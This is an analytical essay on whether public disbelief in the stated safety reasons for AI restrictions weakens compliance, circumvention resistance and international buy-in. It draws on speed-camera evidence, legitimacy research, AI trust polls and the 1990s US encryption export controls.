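# When publics disbelieve the stated safety rationale for AI restrictions

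## What it means to disbelieve a safety rationale

Governments restrict artificial intelligence when they stop firms from selling advanced chips abroad, block particular apps or order a model offline. Companies do so when they withhold models from the public or train them to refuse certain requests. The reason they give in public, the stated rationale, is usually a danger such as a hostile army, a cyberattack or a weapon that a novice could build with a chatbot's help. Many people suspect another reason, like profit, surveillance, rivalry with another country or political punishment. That suspicion could weaken compliance (doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason) and encourage circumvention (getting the forbidden thing by another route). It could also reduce international buy-in, the willingness of other governments to adopt the restriction, enforce it or at least not undercut it.

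Speed cameras are a less technical example of a disbelieved safety rationale. In 2020 Toronto began putting automatic cameras near schools, saying they were for safety. Researchers at the city's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and Toronto Metropolitan University studied 250 school zones. According to SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*, the cameras cut the number of speeding vehicles by 45 per cent, and speeding returned to its old level once the cameras were removed. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, did not believe the stated purpose. He called the cameras "nothing more than a cash grab" (Lethbridge Herald, 2025) a few weeks after vandals cut down 17 of them in two days. The province banned the cameras in November 2025. Brampton, a neighbouring city, kept its cameras running to count vehicles without issuing tickets. Steeves reports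 in *Feeling the need for speed* that the number of vehicles travelling more than 11 km/h over the limit there rose from 31,581 to 71,258 in the first week of the ban.

People can doubt a rationale like Toronto's in three ways that are easily confused. They can disbelieve the danger, thinking that driving 50 km/h past a school hurts nobody. They can disbelieve the motive, accepting that speed kills children but thinking that the city mainly wants the money from fines. Or they can disbelieve the remedy, trusting the city's concern but thinking that cameras only make people brake for fifty metres. Each kind of doubt has a counterpart in AI. Some people think a chatbot can tell a would-be terrorist nothing that a library can't. Others think the company warning about its chatbot wants rules that will burden smaller rivals. Still others take both the danger and the warning seriously, but expect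 an equivalent model to appear abroad within months, so that the restriction achieves nothing.

Each doubt needs its own answer. Laboratory evidence that a model can help with a weapon does little to persuade someone who already accepts this but distrusts the company. The doubts also reinforce each other, as in Ford's argument. Ford wanted large signs with flashing lights instead of fines, and asked, "Why don't we actually slow them down". If a gentler measure would work as well but the rule-maker chose the one that raises money, money starts to look like the reason. People can reason the same way about an AI rule that seems too broad, or seems to have too many gaps, for its stated purpose.

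### Pretext and mixed motives

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the reason the rule-maker adopted the rule. Mixed motives are different: the safety reason is real, and the rule-maker also has another interest that the rule serves. In principle one can tell them apart by imagining the danger gone. A rule-maker with a pretext would adopt the rule anyway. One whose safety reason does real work would not, or would adopt something narrower. Nobody can run that experiment, so outsiders have to infer the answer from timing, from the breadth of the rule and from what officials wrote in private. (Courts have their own tests for pretext, and look at much the same things.)

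Toronto looks like a case of mixed motives. CTV News reported that the city insisted its camera programme was about safety and not revenue, but also that the mayor, Olivia Chow, had posted that the cameras "helped pay for over 900 crossing guards and 18 police officers". The provincial transport minister took the post as confirmation that the cameras were a cash grab. It doesn't quite confirm that, since a city that cared only about children's safety might also spend the fines on crossing guards. But it does show that the city had a second reason to want the cameras, which was enough for a suspicious driver to doubt the safety rationale.

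The stated reason for a rule can be true even if the rule-maker has an ulterior motive. The cameras would still have cut speeding by 45 per cent if the mayor had wanted only money. Showing an ulterior motive doesn't establish whether the danger is real or whether the rule reduces it.

A speaker's motive matters when the listener cannot check the claim. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 50 per cent likely to be real, and then hears an official warn of it. If the official would give the warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't, the listener should now be 90 per cent confident. If the official has so much to gain from the rule that they would give the warning 90 per cent of the time either way, the listener should stay at 50. If they would give it 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 60 per cent when it isn't, the listener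 should move to 60. So it is reasonable to discount a warning from an interested party, but a discounted warning is not evidence that the danger is absent. Anyone with a radar gun can measure speeding, but much of the evidence for AI restrictions is in classified files or inside companies. The public therefore has to rely more on its opinion of the speaker, or on costly signals, which are acts that a sincere party would take and an insincere one would find too burdensome.

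### Export controls in brief

Several of the best-known restrictions on AI are export controls, laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. Many of the items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civil and military applications.

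The controls also apply inside the United States. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States, so an engineer can make one by explaining a controlled design to a foreign colleague. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an employer needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the country if sending it to that person's home country would require one. The rule does not cover citizens, permanent residents, protected persons such as refugees, or research that scientists publish openly.

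The stated rationale for export controls is usually national security, which is among the hardest rationales for outsiders to check. The controls' effectiveness also depends on foreign availability, meaning whether an equivalent product exists outside the controlling country's reach. If one does, people who doubt that the controls will work may be right.

### Fear of penalties and felt duty

Whether this doubt changes what people do depends on why they obey rules. On the deterrence account, people obey because they fear penalties, so their behavior depends on how likely they are to be caught and how severe the penalty would be. A driver who thinks a speed camera exists to raise money still slows down for it, because the fine is the same either way.

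The main rival account starts from legitimacy, people's belief that a rule-maker has the right to be obeyed, apart from any penalty. The psychologist Tom Tyler gave the classic statement of this account in *Why People Obey the Law* (2006, first published in 1990). He concluded that people obey mainly because they respect legitimate authority, and that fear of punishment matters much less. *Obeying the Law in America* cites a review of American drug use in which people's estimates of their chance of arrest and punishment explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in use. In Tyler's theory, legitimacy comes largely from procedural justice, which means that authorities let people have their say, act neutrally, treat them with respect and show trustworthy motives. Disbelief in the stated motive for a rule would weaken the last of these.

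The 5 per cent figure may be small because nearly everyone faces a similarly low risk. In that case, differences in perceived risk can't explain much, even if people would react strongly to a large change. When Brampton switched off its penalty, speeding more than doubled within a week.

The bigger problem is that much of the evidence linking legitimacy to compliance is correlational. People who think well of the police also tend to report obeying the law, but this could be because some people were brought up to be law-abiding and respectful, or because breaking the law leads to unpleasant encounters with the police. The criminologists Nagin and Telep first challenged the evidence in 2017. In their 2020 update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, they still saw no adequate evidence that fairer treatment raises legitimacy and that legitimacy in turn raises compliance. Their deeper objection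 is that beliefs about legitimacy build up over a lifetime, from history, community and family, so a few polite encounters should not be expected to change them much. Tyler replied to the original challenge in 2017 that the existing evidence was good enough to act on.

Telep then helped run one of the better tests. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston to two groups. Officers with 40 hours of procedural justice training patrolled one group, and officers with only a half-day of standard training patrolled the other. Over nine months in each city, crime fell by 14 per cent in the first group relative to the second, and the trained officers made many fewer arrests. Yet residents' ratings of police legitimacy did not differ significantly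 between the groups. The training reduced crime, but the study did not detect the gain in legitimacy that was supposed to explain the reduction. The household surveys may have been too small to detect it (Houston's second round, done by telephone because of the pandemic, reached only 109 people), or crime may have fallen for some other reason.

In the first experiment in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025), 528 Americans read about a man whom local police fined $1,000 and gave 100 hours of community service for a disruptive protest in a park. In one version he was protesting against government corruption, and in the other for the right to treat animals however one likes. Readers of the corruption version rated the police as less legitimate (3.15 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale) and said they would be less willing to comply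 with them (4.78 against 5.49). In a second experiment, the drop extended to a new, unrelated rule about park closing hours. In a third, giving the police a reputation for fair procedure made no difference to willingness to obey. If this carries over, people who regard one restriction as an abuse could be less likely to obey the same rule-maker's next one, even if it is sensible. The participants only reported what they would do, though, and people who say they would defy a park curfew may still obey it.

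I think the fair reading is that legitimacy probably affects compliance, by an amount that nobody has pinned down.

### When disbelief changes behaviour

The two accounts fit together in a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *F* the penalty, *D* the felt duty to obey (put in the same units as money) and *G* the gain from evasion. A person obeys when

*p* × *F* + *D* ≥ *G*.

For example, a person might gain 100 by evading a restriction, face a 5 per cent chance of a 1,000 penalty, and feel a duty to obey worth 60. The expected penalty plus the duty is 50 + 60 = 110, which exceeds the gain, so the person obeys. If disbelief in the rationale halves the duty to 30, the total falls to 80 and the person evades. To restore compliance by enforcement alone, the authorities would have to raise the chance of detection to 7 per cent, so that the total, 70 + 30 = 100, matches the gain.

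The detection rate that secures obedience is (*G* − *D*) / *F*, so the extra enforcement needed to replace lost duty depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, losing 30 points of duty raises the required rate by three percentage points. With a penalty of 100, the same loss raises it from 40 per cent to 70, which is unattainable for most rules. With a penalty of a million, the increase is negligible. Duty can also be negative. Whoever cut down the Toronto cameras took a risk to attack the rule, and deterring a person with a duty of −20 would take a detection rate of 12 per cent at a penalty of 1,000.

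Disbelief changes the behaviour only of people whose gain is between 80 and 110. Those with smaller gains obey whether or not they believe the rationale, and those with larger gains evade either way. If gains in a population run evenly from 0 to 200, halving the duty lowers compliance from 55 per cent to 40. If detection rises to 20 per cent, everybody complies, including those who disbelieve. Disbelief should therefore matter most where enforcement is weak, as it is for an individual who uses a foreign server to reach a blocked app, or for a small reseller abroad.

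Large firms are easy to find, they keep records, and their employees can report them. If they break a rule, they may lose licences and government contracts as well as being fined. A large firm that privately regards a safety rule as a pretext may well obey it to the letter, and express its resentment through lawyers, lobbying and products that stay just inside the limit. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence that it believes the rationale.

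The model treats detection as fixed, but authorities often depend on tip-offs, which a distrustful public may stop supplying. It also counts both respect for the rule-maker and the wish not to cause harm as "duty." Disbelief in the rule-maker's motive undermines the respect but may leave the wish intact, just as a driver who despises the mayor can still slow down for children.

### How much beliefs move support: a French carbon tax

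It is hard to measure the effect of a belief about a policy, because people who dislike a policy tend to believe bad things about it. The economists Douenne and Fabre (2020) found a way around this problem in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*. They surveyed 3,002 French people in February and March 2019, during the Yellow Vests protests, which had begun against rising fuel taxes. They asked about a tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with the revenue paid back equally, at €110 a year for each adult. They introduced it with the words "The government studies...", so that distrust of the government would affect the answers as it would in real life. Only 10 per cent approved of the tax and 70 per cent rejected it. The researchers estimated that 70 per cent of households would gain financially, but only 14 per cent of respondents thought theirs would. Disbelief in the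 remedy was also widespread, as only 17 per cent thought the tax would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

Douenne and Fabre varied the beliefs at random to separate cause from effect. Some respondents read that scientists agree a carbon tax would be effective, and others did not. To vary beliefs about personal gain, the researchers offered versions of the tax that paid the dividend only to the bottom 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of earners. Someone at the 35th percentile had an even chance of seeing the 40 per cent version, and qualifying, or the 30 per cent version, and missing out, so people with the same income and politics had different reasons to expect a gain, by chance. Douenne and Fabre later summarised the results: becoming convinced that one would gain raised the likelihood of accepting the tax by 50 percentage points, and becoming convinced that it would cut emissions raised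 it by 40.

The beliefs were hard to change. The sentence about scientific agreement raised belief in the tax's effectiveness by only about 5 points, so the 40-point effect applies only to the few people it persuaded. The researchers also gave many respondents a personal estimate, correct in five cases out of six, of whether their household would win or lose from the tax. Only 12 per cent of those who wrongly expected to lose accepted the good news, while 82 per cent of those who expected to win and got bad news accepted it. Either distrust of the source or a habit of defending existing opinions could produce that pattern, and Douenne and Fabre could not fully separate the two. The result suggests that a government can't easily talk people out of disbelief in a safety rule's rationale once it has set in. However, the study measured support for a tax that drivers pay whether or not they support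 it, so it doesn't show whether disbelief affects compliance.

### Observing compliance, circumvention and buy-in

Compliance is easiest to observe when someone measures the behaviour itself, first with the penalty in force and then without it, as Brampton's cameras happened to do. For AI rules, the nearest equivalents are licence applications, audits and mandatory company reports. Surveys of intentions are a weaker substitute.

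People hide circumvention, so investigators look for indirect evidence such as seizures, prosecutions, grey-market prices, sudden sales to a country bordering the restricted one, downloads of software that disguises a user's location, and published jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should refuse). Seizures and prosecutions are hard to interpret because they rise both when smuggling increases and when customs officers work harder. Grey-market prices are often better evidence. A high premium suggests that the restriction makes the product hard to get, while a small premium suggests that buyers can evade the restriction without much trouble.

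When a government backs another country's restrictions, it leaves a public record of laws, votes in standards bodies and joint statements, but it may sign more from trade pressure than from belief. Its later conduct is better evidence, especially whether it inspects shipments and refuses licences, and whether it lets its own firms sell what the restricting country has stopped selling. No court can fine a foreign government for declining to join, so the penalty term in the inequality is often close to zero, and the government's decision depends on its own interests and on whether it finds the rationale credible.

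## Who is believed about AI safety rules: the survey evidence

Most Americans want rules for AI, but few trust the companies and officials who would write them. Verasight, a commercial polling firm, found both attitudes in a poll of 1,690 US adults. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies submit their most powerful systems to independent evaluators before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81 per cent would let the federal government block the release of a risky system. Support hardly differed by party, with 91 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of Republicans backing independent review in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

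(That article dates the polling to 18–29 June. The full results and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) both say 18–19 June. The article came out on 29 June, so its later date is probably a slip.)

The 89 per cent figure is probably a little inflated, because the four possible answers ran from strong support to strong opposition, with no option for people who had no view. On questions where Verasight offered that option, between a third and more than half of respondents chose it. Even a generous correction would leave a large majority in favour.

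Respondents also accepted that AI is dangerous. Some 87 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, and 85 per cent that humans could lose the ability to control or shut down AI systems. By contrast, 35 per cent were not at all concerned about the United States falling behind China. So if people are suspicious of safety rules, this is mostly not because they think AI is harmless.

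### What people think companies are after

Verasight reminded respondents that AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry, and asked which of four views best matched theirs:

- 43 per cent said the proposals are "primarily designed to benefit the companies", by favouring established players and blocking competition.
- 15 per cent said the proposals are "equally motivated by public interest and company self-interest".
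- 9 per cent said they are "primarily designed to protect the public", and that the companies are genuinely trying to prevent harm.
- 33 per cent were not sure or did not have enough information.

Among people with an opinion, nearly two-thirds chose the most cynical answer, which describes regulatory capture (regulation that comes to serve the industry it regulates). But the word "primarily" leaves room for mixed motives. Someone who thinks a company is mostly greedy but also somewhat worried would choose the same answer as someone who thinks the worry is entirely feigned, so the 43 per cent is not a count of people who see the safety rationale as a pretext. The question also named no company or proposal, so people were judging the industry as a whole.

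Adults under 30 were more cynical than those over 50 (53 per cent against 39), largely because fewer of them were unsure. In every age group, between 8 and 10 per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey that used a differently worded question, with about 2,000 respondents each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 42 per cent thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind when they build models, and 33 per cent thought they do. The suspicious share is almost the same as in Verasight's survey, but the trusting share is more than three times as large. The two results are compatible, since a person can believe that engineers care about safety and also that the company's lobbyists want rules that hurt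 its rivals.

### Government or company?

Verasight ran a poll during a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over a new model the government had ordered offline. It asked, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. The other 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, which is unsurprising, as only 51 per cent of the sample had heard of Claude.

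Verasight reports that Republicans favoured the government most strongly, by 38 per cent to 9. The administration in the dispute was Republican, so some of them may have sided with it out of party loyalty.

More people took a side when the question was general. Asked who should usually have the final say in safety disputes, 49 per cent chose the government, 15 per cent chose AI companies and 35 per cent were unsure. This time Democrats and Republicans chose the government at almost the same rate, 53 and 52 per cent. In Verasight's survey, the answer option for AI companies even included a reason to choose them, that "they understand the technology better than regulators".

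Other pollsters have found the government well ahead of the companies, barely ahead of them, or behind, depending on the question. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24 (1,007 respondents, 10 and 11 June 2026). Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and only 20 per cent trusted the federal government. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that more people lacked confidence in the government than in companies.

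| Survey | What respondents judged | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who is better trusted to determine whether the disputed model is safe | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 20% (federal) | 15% |
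| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | Whether government can regulate AI effectively, and companies develop and use it responsibly | 67% not confident | 59% not confident |

People choose the government over the companies when they have to pick one, but they doubt both when they rate each separately. An official who reads the 62 per cent as evidence that people trust the government is therefore likely to be disappointed.

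Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent testing of frontier models and government power to block dangerous deployments. Its finding that 71 per cent of Americans want the government involved in AI supports those proposals, so readers can reasonably discount that figure. The 15 per cent for AI companies is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Anthropic and close to Verasight's 14. Independent experts scored highest on Anthropic's list, at 43 per cent. Together with the 89 per cent for independent review, this suggests that people would find a safety claim more credible from someone outside both the companies and the government.

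### Trust follows party

In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026, after a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one, the share had fallen to 61 per cent among Republicans and risen to 74 per cent among Democrats. These shifts partly offset each other, so the national figure rose only from 62 to 67 per cent.

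People may be judging whoever holds office, but the government's AI policies also changed with the president, and a Democrat who wanted stricter rules might have lost confidence for that reason. The question was also about whether the government could regulate "effectively", so a negative answer is closer to doubting that regulation would work than to doubting the motive for it.

Doubts about the current government do not seem to make people want government to have less power. Pew found that three-quarters of Democrats lacked confidence in the government, yet four months later 83 per cent of Democrats told Verasight that the government should be able to block a risky AI system. They may have been thinking of government in general, or of the next government.

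The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech advocacy group, came closer to asking about the government's motives. An article on its website, *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, reports that 69 per cent of respondents to its May 2025 poll were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. A person can be moderately concerned about possible abuse without believing that officials adopted the rule for that purpose. But the result does show that people suspect the government's safety rules as well as the companies'.

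### Messenger effects

Verasight also ran a small experiment on how much the messenger matters. Respondents read about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random half read that Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent figure on the American left, had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it.

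With about 840 people in each group and some allowance for weighting, the margin of error on that five-point difference is about five points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Verasight reports a larger difference among Republicans, whose support fell from 59 per cent to 48. The name may also have pushed people towards the extremes. Mild support fell from 48 per cent to 40, while strong support and strong opposition each rose by three points, though these three-point changes could be due to chance.

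The bill was about ownership, not safety, and a famous politician's name affects people's opinions in ways other than making them suspect a hidden motive. Roughly, an unpopular messenger might lower support for a proposal by a few points overall and by around ten among political opponents. The overall drop would erase the majority for a rule with 52 per cent support, but not for one with 89 per cent.

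### Believing another country's rules

International buy-in for an American restriction may be harder to get because foreign publics mostly trust Washington less than they trust their own capitals.

The most widely cited country figures come from Ipsos (2025), which interviewed 23,216 online adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses them. On average, 54 per cent said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore was highest at 81 per cent, followed by Indonesia at 76 and Malaysia at 73. Britain was at 39, Japan at 32 and the United States last at 31. The samples exclude people who are not online, a large part of the population in some of these countries, so the results are more reliable for Japan than for Indonesia.

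The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries a similar question in spring 2025. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, with shares ranging from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. Among Americans, 44 per cent had at least some trust, 13 points more than Ipsos found at about the same time. Pew asked about trust in the country and Ipsos about trust in the government, which may account for much of the gap.

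Pew also asked about three powers that might set the rules for everybody else. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, the medians across the 25 countries were:

| Rule-maker | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States on AI, while most of the European publics surveyed broadly distrusted it. Only 13 per cent of Americans and 7 per cent of Japanese trusted China on AI.

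People's trust in a country to regulate AI depended heavily on their general opinion of that country. Among Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57 per cent trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the political right trusted the United States to do so, against 15 per cent of those on the left. Few of these respondents can have known much about American AI policy, so their answers probably reflected what they thought of America. If so, better evidence about a particular danger would do little to change them.

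A government may still join a restriction that its public distrusts, since few voters follow licensing rules for computer chips. But joining is harder to defend at home, particularly if domestic firms lose sales.

Handing AI oversight to an international body would not necessarily solve the problem of public distrust. RSIS, a think tank at a Singaporean university, published a national survey, *Trust as a Strategic Asset*, in November 2025. Respondents trusted Singapore's government, universities and military to oversee AI, but had little confidence in international organisations, the United States or China.

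Americans may be more open to the idea. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a scale of one to ten, 48 per cent gave a ten for how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. The researchers then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

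The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, even though 72 per cent had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those more worried about a Chinese lead were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

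Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion, but it could equally come from people who have considered everyone on the list and trust none of them. The list had no "don't know" option to separate the two groups, and a good explanation might win over the first more easily than the second. The question was also about who should run the systems, which requires more trust than inspecting them.

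### Experiments on the rules themselves

When people are asked directly what they think of companies and governments, their answers may reflect a general mood. Political scientists often use a conjoint experiment instead, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. If people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason, because nothing else differs systematically.

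Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or strengthening innovation), who developed them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally).

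People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred government proposals to company ones, and international rules to national ones, but by only about a quarter as much. These figures somewhat understate the preferences, because the two proposals matched on any given feature in about 43 per cent of pairs, so that feature could not affect the choice. After adjusting for this, people chose safety over innovation about 60 per cent of the time, and government proposals over company ones only about 53 per cent of the time.

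Results varied by country. Safety came out ahead in all seven, though in China the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred rules written by government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Respondents preferred international rules in every country except the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

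So a rule's purpose seems to matter much more than who writes it. This seems inconsistent with the Verasight survey, in which 43 per cent said that companies' proposals mainly serve the companies. The likely explanation is that Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents the purpose of each proposal, so anyone who suspected that a company's "safety" rule was really meant to keep out competitors could not act on that suspicion. The experiment shows how people choose when they accept the stated purpose, which they often refuse to do in real disputes.

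Before the experiment, respondents also said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Seeing AI as risky predicted their answers, but neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms did once the researchers had accounted for other characteristics. This fits the American polls, in which people who distrust the rule-makers want the rules anyway.

People also find some reasons for regulating AI more compelling than others. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity). Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

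Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This tests what might get somebody to sign a petition, which is different from what they believe. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the bottom theme may still be convincing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84 per cent of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should address it. The sample of three messages per theme is also small. A single badly received line about an AI therapist dragged down the whole mental health theme, and a better-written extinction message might have done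 better. Even so, the results are a practical difficulty for anyone defending a restriction on frontier models. People say they worry about the dangers that such restrictions usually address, such as weapons and loss of control, but other dangers move them more.

### What the surveys leave out

Only three of these surveys included anything close to a question about motive: Verasight's on companies' proposals, the five-country survey's on developers, and FIRE's on silencing critics. None of them measured whether respondents believed the official reason for a particular restriction. Most of the others had questions about general trust or competence.

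Hardly any of the research observes what people do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and another 12.4 per cent on survey experiments. The listed method closest to observing behaviour, the analysis of social media posts, accounted for 4.4 per cent. To find out whether disbelief makes people evade an AI rule, researchers would have to observe behaviour, as in the Toronto speed camera research.

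The polls also mostly sampled the wrong people for predicting compliance. Almost none of the 1,690 adults in Verasight's sample will ever have to submit an AI system for independent review, so the requirement places no burden on them and their support for it is weak evidence about compliance. Whether a safety rule works depends on decisions by engineers, company lawyers, chip resellers and foreign trade officials, and none of these polls sampled them separately. The general public's opinion matters directly when a rule stops ordinary people from using something they want. Otherwise it matters because voters can reward or punish the politicians who make the rules.

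## US export controls on encryption, 1991–2000

In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key (in effect, a long number) can read it. Many programmers and civil libertarians suspected that the government also wanted encryption to stay weak at home, where the law set no limit. American companies and programmers had to decide whether to obey a restriction whose stated purpose many of them doubted, and their actions provide evidence about behaviour that the AI polls lack.

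### Munitions, licences and the 40-bit deal

Until late 1996, most encryption software was on the State Department's US Munitions List, along with guns and missiles, and companies needed a licence to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged whether an export would harm national security. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress ordered in 1993, gives the fullest account of the rules. Officials had no deadline for deciding on an application and could refuse it on very general grounds without giving reasons, and no court could review the decision. The rules for the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods were much less strict. Officials there had 120 days to decide and had to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and applicants could challenge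 the decision in court.

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, reached a deal with the government that let mass-market software move to the less restrictive export list if it used one of two approved algorithms with a key of no more than 40 bits. The deal also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys used to exchange secret keys. (Public keys must be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection.) Banks could already export encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American-controlled firms abroad could usually get a licence to use encryption stronger than 40 bits themselves. The 1996 study's committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the limit most likely came from political compromise.

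A 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. An attacker with no cleverer method simply tries every key. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second and found the right one after eight days. At that speed, the whole search would take:

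| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The message was an order form sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption and wanted looser rules, offered $1,000 to anyone who could break another 40-bit message. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, did it in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

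The 56-bit key belonged to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted for unclassified data in the 1970s. The committee judged in 1996 that DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

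These contests showed the public how little protection an exportable product gave, but not why the government had chosen 40 bits. The intelligence that the rule preserved stayed secret.

### Which motive?

After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded that the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world. The other was to give the government "a tool for monitoring and influencing the commercial development of cryptography", because any vendor that wanted to export had to show its product to the government first.

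The suspected purpose of the controls was to keep encryption weak at home without passing a law. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second, stronger version of a program for the home market was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions was not, so a vendor would tend to ship the weak version everywhere.

To a considerable extent, the export controls also weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in American shops, but the downloadable version had to be exportable, so it was limited to 40 bits. Because downloading was so much easier, the weak version became far more common even in the United States. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother. Even the FBI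 told the committee that the controls had quite possibly slowed the spread of encryption among Americans and reduced its sales.

It is harder to establish whether the government wanted this effect, but some evidence suggests that parts of it did. A 1991 Senate bill included a statement that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured requiring encryption sold in the United States to give the police access. The government also kept offering to relax export limits for products with key escrow, in which someone holds a copy of the key for government access. Its own escrow design, the Clipper chip, was intended for American telephones.

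However, the exemptions fit the stated purpose rather well. The rules allowed stronger encryption for banks and American-controlled firms, which were less likely to be intelligence targets. They also exempted products that only verified a user's identity or detected tampering, since those hide nothing from an eavesdropper. The Clinton administration officially opposed legal restrictions on encryption at home, and Netscape was free to sell its 128-bit browser in the United States. The controls also date from the 1950s, when almost all users of cryptography were military and there was no consumer market to weaken.

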